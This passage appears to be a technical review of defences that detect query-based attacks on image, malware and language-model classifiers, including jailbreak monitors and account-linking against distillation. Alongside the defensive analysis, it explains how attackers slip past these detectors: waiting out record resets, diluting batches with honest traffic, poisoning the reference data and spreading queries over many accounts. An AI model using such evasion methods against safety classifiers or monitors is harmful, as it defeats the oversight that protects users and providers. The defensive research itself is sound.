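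*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Hooda and colleagues, 2023) presented OARS, an adaptive attack that raised success rates against four similarity detectors from nearly 0% to nearly 100% on several datasets.

Li, Zhang and colleagues designed query provenance analysis (QPA) in response to OARS. QPA links each query to the most similar earlier one, but only if the two pictures are more alike than about 90% of ordinary pictures are. It adds up the similarities along all the links in a group.

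Suppose an ordinary detector flags two pictures if they share 80% of their features, and an attacker evades it by letting any two queries share only 30%. If 30% is enough for a link, 200 queries form 199 links, whose similarities add up to about 60. Three frames from an innocent video might share 90% of their features, but their two links add up to only 1.8. Averaging the links instead of adding them would rank the video as more suspicious than the attack.

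QPA then checks whether the highest total stands out from the rest, using Grubbs's test:

*G* = (*Y*ₘₐₓ − *Ȳ*) / *s*,

where *Y*ₘₐₓ is the highest total, *Ȳ* the average and *s* the standard deviation. If 19 groups have a total of 2 and one has 60, *G* is 4.25. The cut-off for 20 groups is 2.88 at the 1% level that QPA uses, so the group stands out.

A long innocent video can also have a high total, so QPA depends heavily on the neural network that checks each group's shape. In tests with HopSkipJumpAttack, removing the network raised the false positive rate from 0% to 5.3% of innocent queries. With the network, QPA flagged 0.23% of the frames in the YouTube retest, in which Blacklight had flagged nearly a third. Li, Zhang and colleagues did not test a fixed camera running all day, which could be a harder case because its stills would gather around one scene much as an attacker's probes gather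 around one point.

Several simultaneous attacks might hide one another, because each high total also raises the average and standard deviation. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested this by mixing the first 200 queries of four attacks into normal traffic. QPA still caught 97% of the attack queries when all four attacks started from the same image, and 94% when they started from different images.

### How QPA did against adapted attacks

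OARS did far worse against QPA than against Blacklight or PIHA. In one run that Li, Zhang and colleagues traced on ImageNet, the attack beat Blacklight after 3,075 queries and PIHA after 2,839. It stopped after 614 queries against QPA without finding a usable direction. None of those 614 queries was close enough to an earlier one to set off an ordinary pair-by-pair alarm.

The attack worked best on CIFAR-10, where one version succeeded on 20% of pictures and another on 18%. QPA doesn't check a group until it contains more than 15 queries, and these attacks can fool the classifier on some pictures within ten queries.

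These results are strong evidence that QPA works against OARS, but OARS was designed to beat detectors that compare pairs of queries. An attack designed to beat QPA would try to break up the groups instead. Li, Zhang and colleagues argue that the larger steps this requires would make attacks fail more often, but they did not build and test such an attack.

QPA is also weaker than Blacklight against a patient attacker, because it needs more queries before it can raise an alarm. It clears its records every 24 hours. Li, Zhang and colleagues calculate that an attacker who waits for each clearing, sending about 20 queries a day, would need 333 days for an average attack of 6,721 queries. But more than half of the queries behind that average come from attacks on handwritten digits, which took much longer than the others. The same calculation for each attack on CIFAR-10 gives much shorter times.

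| Attack | Queries needed | Queries before QPA fires | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| SurFree | 167 | 45.2 | 4 |
| Square Attack | 390 | 18.0 | 22 |
| Boundary Attack | 605 | 20.5 | 30 |
| NES | 707 | 18.9 | 37 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 1,246 | 19.3 | 65 |
| QEBA | 2,620 | 19.3 | 136 |

A service could run Blacklight alongside QPA. An attacker would then need both patience and a way to keep the queries apart, but the service would also get Blacklight's false alarms on video. Extending QPA's window to 30 days instead would avoid those false alarms and raise the shortest time in the table to nearly four months, though QPA's storage grows in proportion to the number of queries it keeps.

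GWAD and the first phase of Lee and colleagues' detector also resisted OARS, but Lee and colleagues used only 20 pictures from each collection. A true success rate of up to about 14% could still produce no successes on 20 pictures. Their CIFAR-10 result doesn't show that the new detector is better than Blacklight, because OARS failed every time against Blacklight too. By contrast, Li, Zhang and colleagues had found success rates of 82% and 98% for the same two attacks. The ImageNet comparison is more informative because OARS often succeeded against Blacklight there.

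### What a refusal gives away

A similarity detector sorts queries into "too similar" and "allowed", so it has its own decision boundary. Each refusal reveals some information about where that boundary lies. Feng and colleagues point out that banning an account also reveals information. But if the service answers every query to keep the detector secret, the attacker gets the answers the attack needs.

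One solution is to delay the response, as Chen and colleagues suggest. If a detector fires on the seventh query and the service answers another 100 before acting, an attacker who needs 1,205 answers gets only about 9% of them. The same delay would be a bad idea against SurFree's untargeted attack, which needs only 167 answers and would get nearly two thirds of them.

A service can also make its refusals less informative. The random rounding in Lee and colleagues' first phase sometimes lets through a query that is too similar. On CIFAR-10, this led OARS to settle on random changes of up to 13.7 per pixel value, compared with 14.9 without the rounding, and the smaller changes weren't enough to avoid detection. QPA's refusals also reveal less, because they depend on a whole group of queries and not on one distance.

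The service could instead hide its reaction by repeating the answer it gave to the earlier, similar query. For a camera's stills, that answer would usually be right. An attacker probing the boundary would keep getting the same label and learn little from it. But an attacker could submit a misclassified copy of someone's picture first, so that the owner later received the wrong answer. The service would also miss small changes that matter, such as a person entering an empty car park.

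### Misleading scores for everyone

Services that return scores can mislead attackers without identifying them. Chen et al. (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, proposed altering the scores while leaving the predicted class unchanged. Under a score-based attack of 2,500 queries, a CIFAR-10 classifier with this defence still classified 80.59% of images correctly, compared with 67.44% for the best earlier defence.

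This defence was also vulnerable to an informed attacker. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, found that a simple change of tactics cut accuracy under attack on ImageNet from 61.7% to 41.5%. They designed a replacement that alters the top class's lead over the runner-up, which a soft-label attacker tries to reduce. It divides the possible leads into intervals of length *τ*. If *L* is the true lead and *b* is the start of its interval, the defence returns one of two values:

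- *b* + *hτ* + (1 − *h*)(*L* − *b*), which falls as the attacker makes progress
- *b* + *hτ* − *h*(*L* − *b*), which rises as the attacker makes progress

Here *h* is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The defence switches between the two formulas in narrow bands. The table shows what an attacker making steady progress would see with *τ* = 8 and *h* = 0.3, settings that Fu and colleagues use as an illustration.

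| True lead | Lead returned |
|---|---|
| 5.2 | 0.84 |
| 4.4 | 5.48 |
| 3.6 | 1.32 |
| 2.8 | 4.36 |

The attacker can't tell from these numbers whether a change helped. In ImageNet tests by Fu and colleagues, this defence did better than the one by Chen et al., even when the attacker adapted to it.

Honest customers receive the altered scores too. For example, a clinic that sends low-confidence scans to a doctor would rely on distorted scores. The defence also does nothing against hard-label attacks, because it never changes the predicted class. It could still complement the detector by Chen, Carlini and Wagner, which fails when a service returns accurate probabilities.

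### Attacks that form no cluster

Adversarial examples often work on more than one classifier, so an attacker may be able to prepare one on a substitute model and send the service only the finished picture. Lee and colleagues note that the substitute's training data must closely resemble the target's, and that training a substitute for a complex classifier takes a lot of computing power. If the attacker overcomes these obstacles, the service receives a single query and has nothing to compare it with.

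The defence then has to come from the classifier. Li and colleagues combined Blacklight with adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to handle altered pictures by including them in its training data. They trained three CIFAR-10 networks this way and used them together. A substitute-model attack never succeeded against the combination, and Blacklight worked as well as before. However, this test covered only one attack on small pictures. Fu and colleagues also note that adversarial training takes a lot of computation, lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures and often works poorly against unfamiliar attacks.

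An attacker can also start on a substitute model and finish with a short search on the real service. To estimate how short a search Blacklight could detect, Li and colleagues removed some of the recorded queries from five attacks. With 50 queries left, Blacklight detected at least 89% of runs of every attack. With ten left, it detected 91% of HopSkipJumpAttack runs, but only 48% of Boundary Attack runs and 31% of hard-label NES runs. They also simulated an attacker who could calculate the best direction perfectly and needed about three queries, and Blacklight detected 81% of those attacks.

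Copying a model with ordinary pictures, as Atli and colleagues did, leaves no cluster either. A volume alarm is more useful here, because their attack used 100,000 queries. At 100 queries a day per account, the attack would take 2.7 years with one account, or ten days with 100 accounts.

The simplest attack without a cluster is to try different natural photographs until one gets through. Suppose a moderation filter misses each prohibited photograph independently with a 2% chance. An attacker with 50 unrelated prohibited photographs then has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Neither a similarity detector nor a test of whether queries depend on earlier answers would reveal much, but counting rejections would help. If the service locks an account at its eleventh rejected upload in a day, the attacker's chance falls to about 20% per account per day.

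## Does cluster detection work for malware, text and language models?

Most of the detectors described so far work on images, whose pixel values an attacker can change by tiny amounts. Programs and sentences can't be changed this way. A malware classifier typically represents a program as a list of ones and zeros that record which features it has, such as a call to a particular system function. As *MalProtect* points out, an attacker can't add 0.05 to a system call. The smallest change adds or removes a whole feature, and the program must still do its job afterwards.

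Attacks that take larger steps need fewer queries. In the malware tests by Rashid and Such, who designed MalProtect, 100 queries or fewer were usually enough, so one account limited to 100 requests a day could usually finish an attack in a day.

Distance between queries also means something different for programs and text than it does for images. An attacker who spreads image queries further apart has to change the images more visibly. In a program, the attacker can add code that never runs, so two versions may differ in hundreds of features and behave identically. Text has the opposite problem, because two reviews that differ only by the word "not" are near-duplicates with opposite meanings, and a classifier should label them differently.

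Innocent text can also be very repetitive. Suppose a shop uses a language model to answer customers' emails and puts the same 300 words of instructions before each one. If the emails average 30 words, about 91% of the average request is the same text. A developer who scans each night's version of a program also sends near-duplicates all year.

### Blacklight on film reviews

Li and colleagues adapted Blacklight to text by replacing each word with its embedding, a list of numbers that represents the word's meaning. The detector then rounds the numbers and hashes overlapping segments, as it does for pictures. The segments and fingerprints are shorter because a sentence contains less data to sample.

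They tested it with three attacks on a classifier of film reviews from the website IMDB.

| Attack | Success rate without Blacklight | Average queries | Share of attack queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 86% | 537 | 99.7% |
| TextFooler | 100% | 669 | 99.7% |
| Hard Label | 100% | 4,642 | 99.9% |

Blacklight detected every attack, on average at the second query, and no attack succeeded when the service refused flagged queries. It did slightly better here than on most image attacks, probably because text attacks change only a few words and leave many segments unchanged, whereas an image attack may alter nearly every pixel.

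The false positive rate was 0.49%. But different people wrote those reviews in their own words, so the rate may not hold for customers who use templates. For the shop's emails, about nine tenths of each fingerprint would come from the fixed instructions. Blacklight fires when two fingerprints share more than half their hashes, so it would flag nearly every email after the first. The service could avoid this by fingerprinting only the email, if it knows where the instructions end.

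### Six scores for a suspicious program

Rashid and Such found that similarity alone worked poorly for malware, so MalProtect combines several signals. It keeps the last 10,000 queries from all users and gives each new program six scores, based on:

- how few features separate it from the closest earlier query
- how many features it shares with an earlier query
- how many features it has in total, compared once with the training data and once with the recorded queries
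- how badly an autoencoder reconstructs it, again compared once with each

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it. It does this well for programs like those it trained on, so a large error suggests that a program is unusual.

The first two scores work together. They are

*S*₁ = (average difference − smallest difference) / average difference

*S*₂ = (largest overlap − average overlap) / average overlap,

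where the averages come from pairs of programs in the training data. Suppose two programs typically differ in 60 features and share 25. An attacker starts with malware that has 40 features and adds three, which gives an *S*₁ of 57/60, or 0.95. If the attacker adds 50 features instead, *S*₁ drops to 0.17. But the malware still needs its original 40 features to work, so *S*₂ is 15/25, or 0.6, in both cases.

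A small model, either a logistic regression or a neural network, then combines the six scores to detect whether an attack is under way. If it detects one, the service returns "malware" regardless of the classifier's output, so the attacker sees only another failed attempt.

Rashid and Such compared MalProtect with three earlier kinds of detector on two collections of Android programs and one of Windows programs. The table shows the average share of attacks that succeeded when the attacker had the classifier's training data. The MalProtect figures are for the better of its two versions.

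| Programs | Simple similarity | PRADA | Nearest neighbours | MalProtect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android, AndroZoo | 57.5% | 46.9% | 37.5% | 13% |
| Windows, SLEIPNIR | 43.8% | 19.3% | 50.3% | 5% |
| Android, DREBIN | 71.3% | 62.0% | 69.9% | 6% |

MalProtect detected these attacks after two to six queries. The simple similarity detector counted differing features and was not Blacklight, so the comparison doesn't show how well Blacklight would work on malware.

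The most influential of the six scores, the autoencoder's error compared with the training data, doesn't use the record of past queries. Part of MalProtect's advantage may therefore come from recognising unusual programs one at a time, and the results are better evidence for combining signals than for looking for clusters.

The dependence on a short record matters less for the same reason. At a million queries a day, 10,000 queries go by in about 14 minutes, so a slow attacker could easily outlast the four scores that use the record, but the other two would still work. A longer record would be slow to check. Checking 10,000 queries took up to 0.4 to 0.6 seconds, and the time grows in proportion to the record's length, so a full day's record would take 40 to 60 seconds per query.

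MalProtect's false positive rate was close to the classifier's alone, while PRADA's was much higher on nearly all the collections. Adversarial programs made up 10% to 90% of the test traffic, far more than most services would receive. The innocent programs were random samples, so the test did not cover a developer who scans a new version of the same program every night.

Rashid and Such also tested an attacker who knew exactly how MalProtect worked and removed some features at each step to make the queries look more normal. This barely helped. A stronger attacker might choose each change to keep the autoencoder's error low. But the attacks changed lists of features, not actual programs. Rashid and Such cite research in which only a little over 60% of programs altered this way still ran, so real attacks would probably succeed less often than in the tests.

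### Safety classifiers for language models

Companies that offer language models often use a separate classifier to block dangerous requests, such as those for help with making weapons. The classifier scores each request and blocks it if the score passes a threshold. Its decision boundary divides the requests it blocks from those it allows, and a request is close to the boundary if a small edit would change the decision. Innocent requests can also be close to the boundary. If a nurse asks which dose of a drug is fatal, the question may score just below the threshold every time.

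A service might close any account that sends more than ten blocked requests in a day. This rule is a volume alarm, like the limit on rejected pictures, because it counts blocked requests without comparing them. An attacker can get around it by using more accounts.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026) describes an automated attack that was hard to stop one interaction at a time but raised many flags, and it recommends monitoring batches of traffic. One example it gives is banning accounts for repeated flags, so batch monitoring includes volume alarms as well as methods that examine what the requests contain.

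### Comparing a batch with attack-free traffic

A two-sample test checks whether two collections of data are likely to have come from the same source. In 2026, *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* proposed using one to find jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a language model break its safety rules. The test compares the model's hidden states (the numbers it computes internally as it processes each prompt) for a batch of recent prompts with those for traffic known to contain no attacks. It needs no examples of attacks, and its output includes the internal features that differ most, which an analyst can investigate first.

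On a dataset of jailbreaks for the Llama 3 model, the test detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. Both the jailbreaks and the innocent prompts fell into two groups, direct requests and requests inside a longer scaffold of text. A batch of harmless prompts might therefore also look different from the reference if unusually many of them were scaffolded.

This method looks for a broad shift in traffic. A cluster of near-duplicates could cause one, but so could hundreds of prompts with little wording in common.

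Liu and colleagues measured how well a similar test copes when honest traffic dilutes an attack. Their attackers were copying language models, and their test compared the meaning of the queries instead of the model's hidden states. It turns each query into a list of numbers and calculates the maximum mean discrepancy,

MMD² = *A*(honest, honest) + *A*(batch, batch) − 2*A*(honest, batch),

where *A* is the average similarity between queries from the two collections in brackets. If honest queries have an average similarity of 0.4 to one another, attack queries 0.6 to one another, and the two kinds 0.3 to each other, a batch made up entirely of attack queries scores 0.4 + 0.6 − 0.6, or 0.4. Two honest batches score about zero.

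Dilution weakens this signal quickly. If a fraction *ρ* of the batch is hostile, the expected score is *ρ*² times that of a fully hostile batch. When 10% of the batch is hostile, the score falls from 0.4 to 0.004, and at 5% it falls to 0.001. The random variation between honest batches is inversely proportional to batch size, so, as with a margin detector, the batch must be about four times as large if the attacker's share halves.

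Liu and colleagues tested 14 combinations of attack and honest traffic, in batches of 1,500 queries.

| Attackers' share of batch | Attack queries | Batches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.3% |
| 5% | 75 | 59.0% |
| 10% | 150 | 93.7% |
| 25% | 375 | 100% |

The first row is the false positive rate per honest batch. A service with a million queries a day would have 667 batches and about two false alarms a day. In another test on five of the combinations, the detection rate at a 5% share was 74.4% with batches of 1,500 but only 1.2% with batches of 100.

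These figures are more relevant to large copying campaigns than to slow searches. To make up 5% of a million daily queries, an attacker has to send 50,000 a day. The service could test each account separately, but an account that sends 20 queries a day would take 75 days to fill one batch.

The test also depends on a reference free of attack queries. When Liu and colleagues made attack queries 5% of the reference, the test flagged 62.7% of honest batches and only 0.3% of batches with a 5% attack share. The reference now resembled the diluted attacks more than honest traffic. A patient attacker might cause this by sending queries while the service collects the reference. Honest traffic also changes on its own. If a large law firm joined and suddenly sent 10% of the service's queries, the test could mistake the firm for an attacker.

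Attackers partly evaded detection by choosing queries that looked more like honest ones. In one setting, detection at a 5% share fell from 84% to 70%, but the accuracy of the stolen copy also fell, from 76.4% to 67.4%. At a 10% share, the test still caught every batch.

### Testing what a suspicious prompt can do

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied how to keep detecting jailbreaks as they change. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 innocent prompts, dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month caught 95.8% of later jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Retraining it every week on its own labels raised this to 99.7%, the same as retraining on human labels.

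Self-training works only if new jailbreaks resemble old ones, so Piet and colleagues added a second method, active monitoring, that needs no training:

1. It selects prompts to which the model gave a harmful response.
2. A language model separates the harmful request from the text around it.
3. The monitor combines that surrounding text with ten other harmful requests, each for a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small test model.
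4. It flags the original prompt if the responses contain at least five kinds of harm.

Active monitoring is based on the idea that a general-purpose jailbreak should work for many requests, however the jailbreak is worded. When it wrongly flagged 1% of innocent prompts, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful response and 81.5% of all attempts. For two kinds of automated jailbreak that were absent from the data, it caught 51% and 79% of the prompts that produced harmful responses, while the self-trained detector caught 10% and 14%.

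A 1% false positive rate is high for a busy service, because a million innocent prompts would cause about 10,000 false flags. Piet and colleagues therefore suggest using the detector to bring possible new threats to analysts. They limited the study to single messages and to attackers who don't try to avoid the detector. The prompts date from 2023, when models were much weaker.

Neither method checks for near-duplicates or for a shift within a batch. Both evaluate prompts one at a time, and the "distribution shift" in the paper's subtitle refers to the change in jailbreaks over months. Active monitoring would miss most attempts in a search for a jailbreak, because it ignores those that produce no harmful response.

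But a similarity detector would probably find clusters in the dataset easily. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks reuse just 76 templates from a website, an average of about 39 per template, each with a different harmful request inserted. Such a cluster would mean that many people had copied a popular text, not that one attacker was searching near the boundary. Harmless prompts that spread online would form the same kind of cluster.

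### How AI companies link accounts

Anthropic says the three laboratories that copied Claude used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, fewer than Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows in one minute. Some accounts must have sent far more, but a limit on each account would have done little to stop the campaigns as a whole.

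The attackers also used cover queries. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its copying queries with unrelated customers' requests, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026).

Anthropic linked the accounts through shared payment methods and coordinated timing, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Accuses 3 Chinese Companies Of Mass AI Data Harvesting*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns* adds network addresses, request metadata and reports from other companies, and lists tools for detecting coordinated accounts among Anthropic's defences. These signals can show that accounts belong together even if their requests have nothing in common. A service could then run a similarity or margin detector on the whole group of accounts, which would remove much of the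 benefit of dividing an attack among them.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) gave early evidence that new methods had reduced the data distillation campaigns collect by around 90% to 99%. But a company can measure only the copying it recognises, so the true reduction would be smaller if some attackers switched to methods its detectors miss.

Published cases can illustrate how attackers behave, but they can't show what share of attackers a detector catches or how many honest customers it flags. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and describes them as the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones.

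Measuring those rates would require real traffic with the attackers labelled. Piet and colleagues built their dataset from public sources because, they say, privacy restrictions make it impractical to test on providers' traffic. Outside researchers therefore cannot directly measure how often a similarity detector would flag the shop with its template, or how many queries a coordinated group sends before a company notices.
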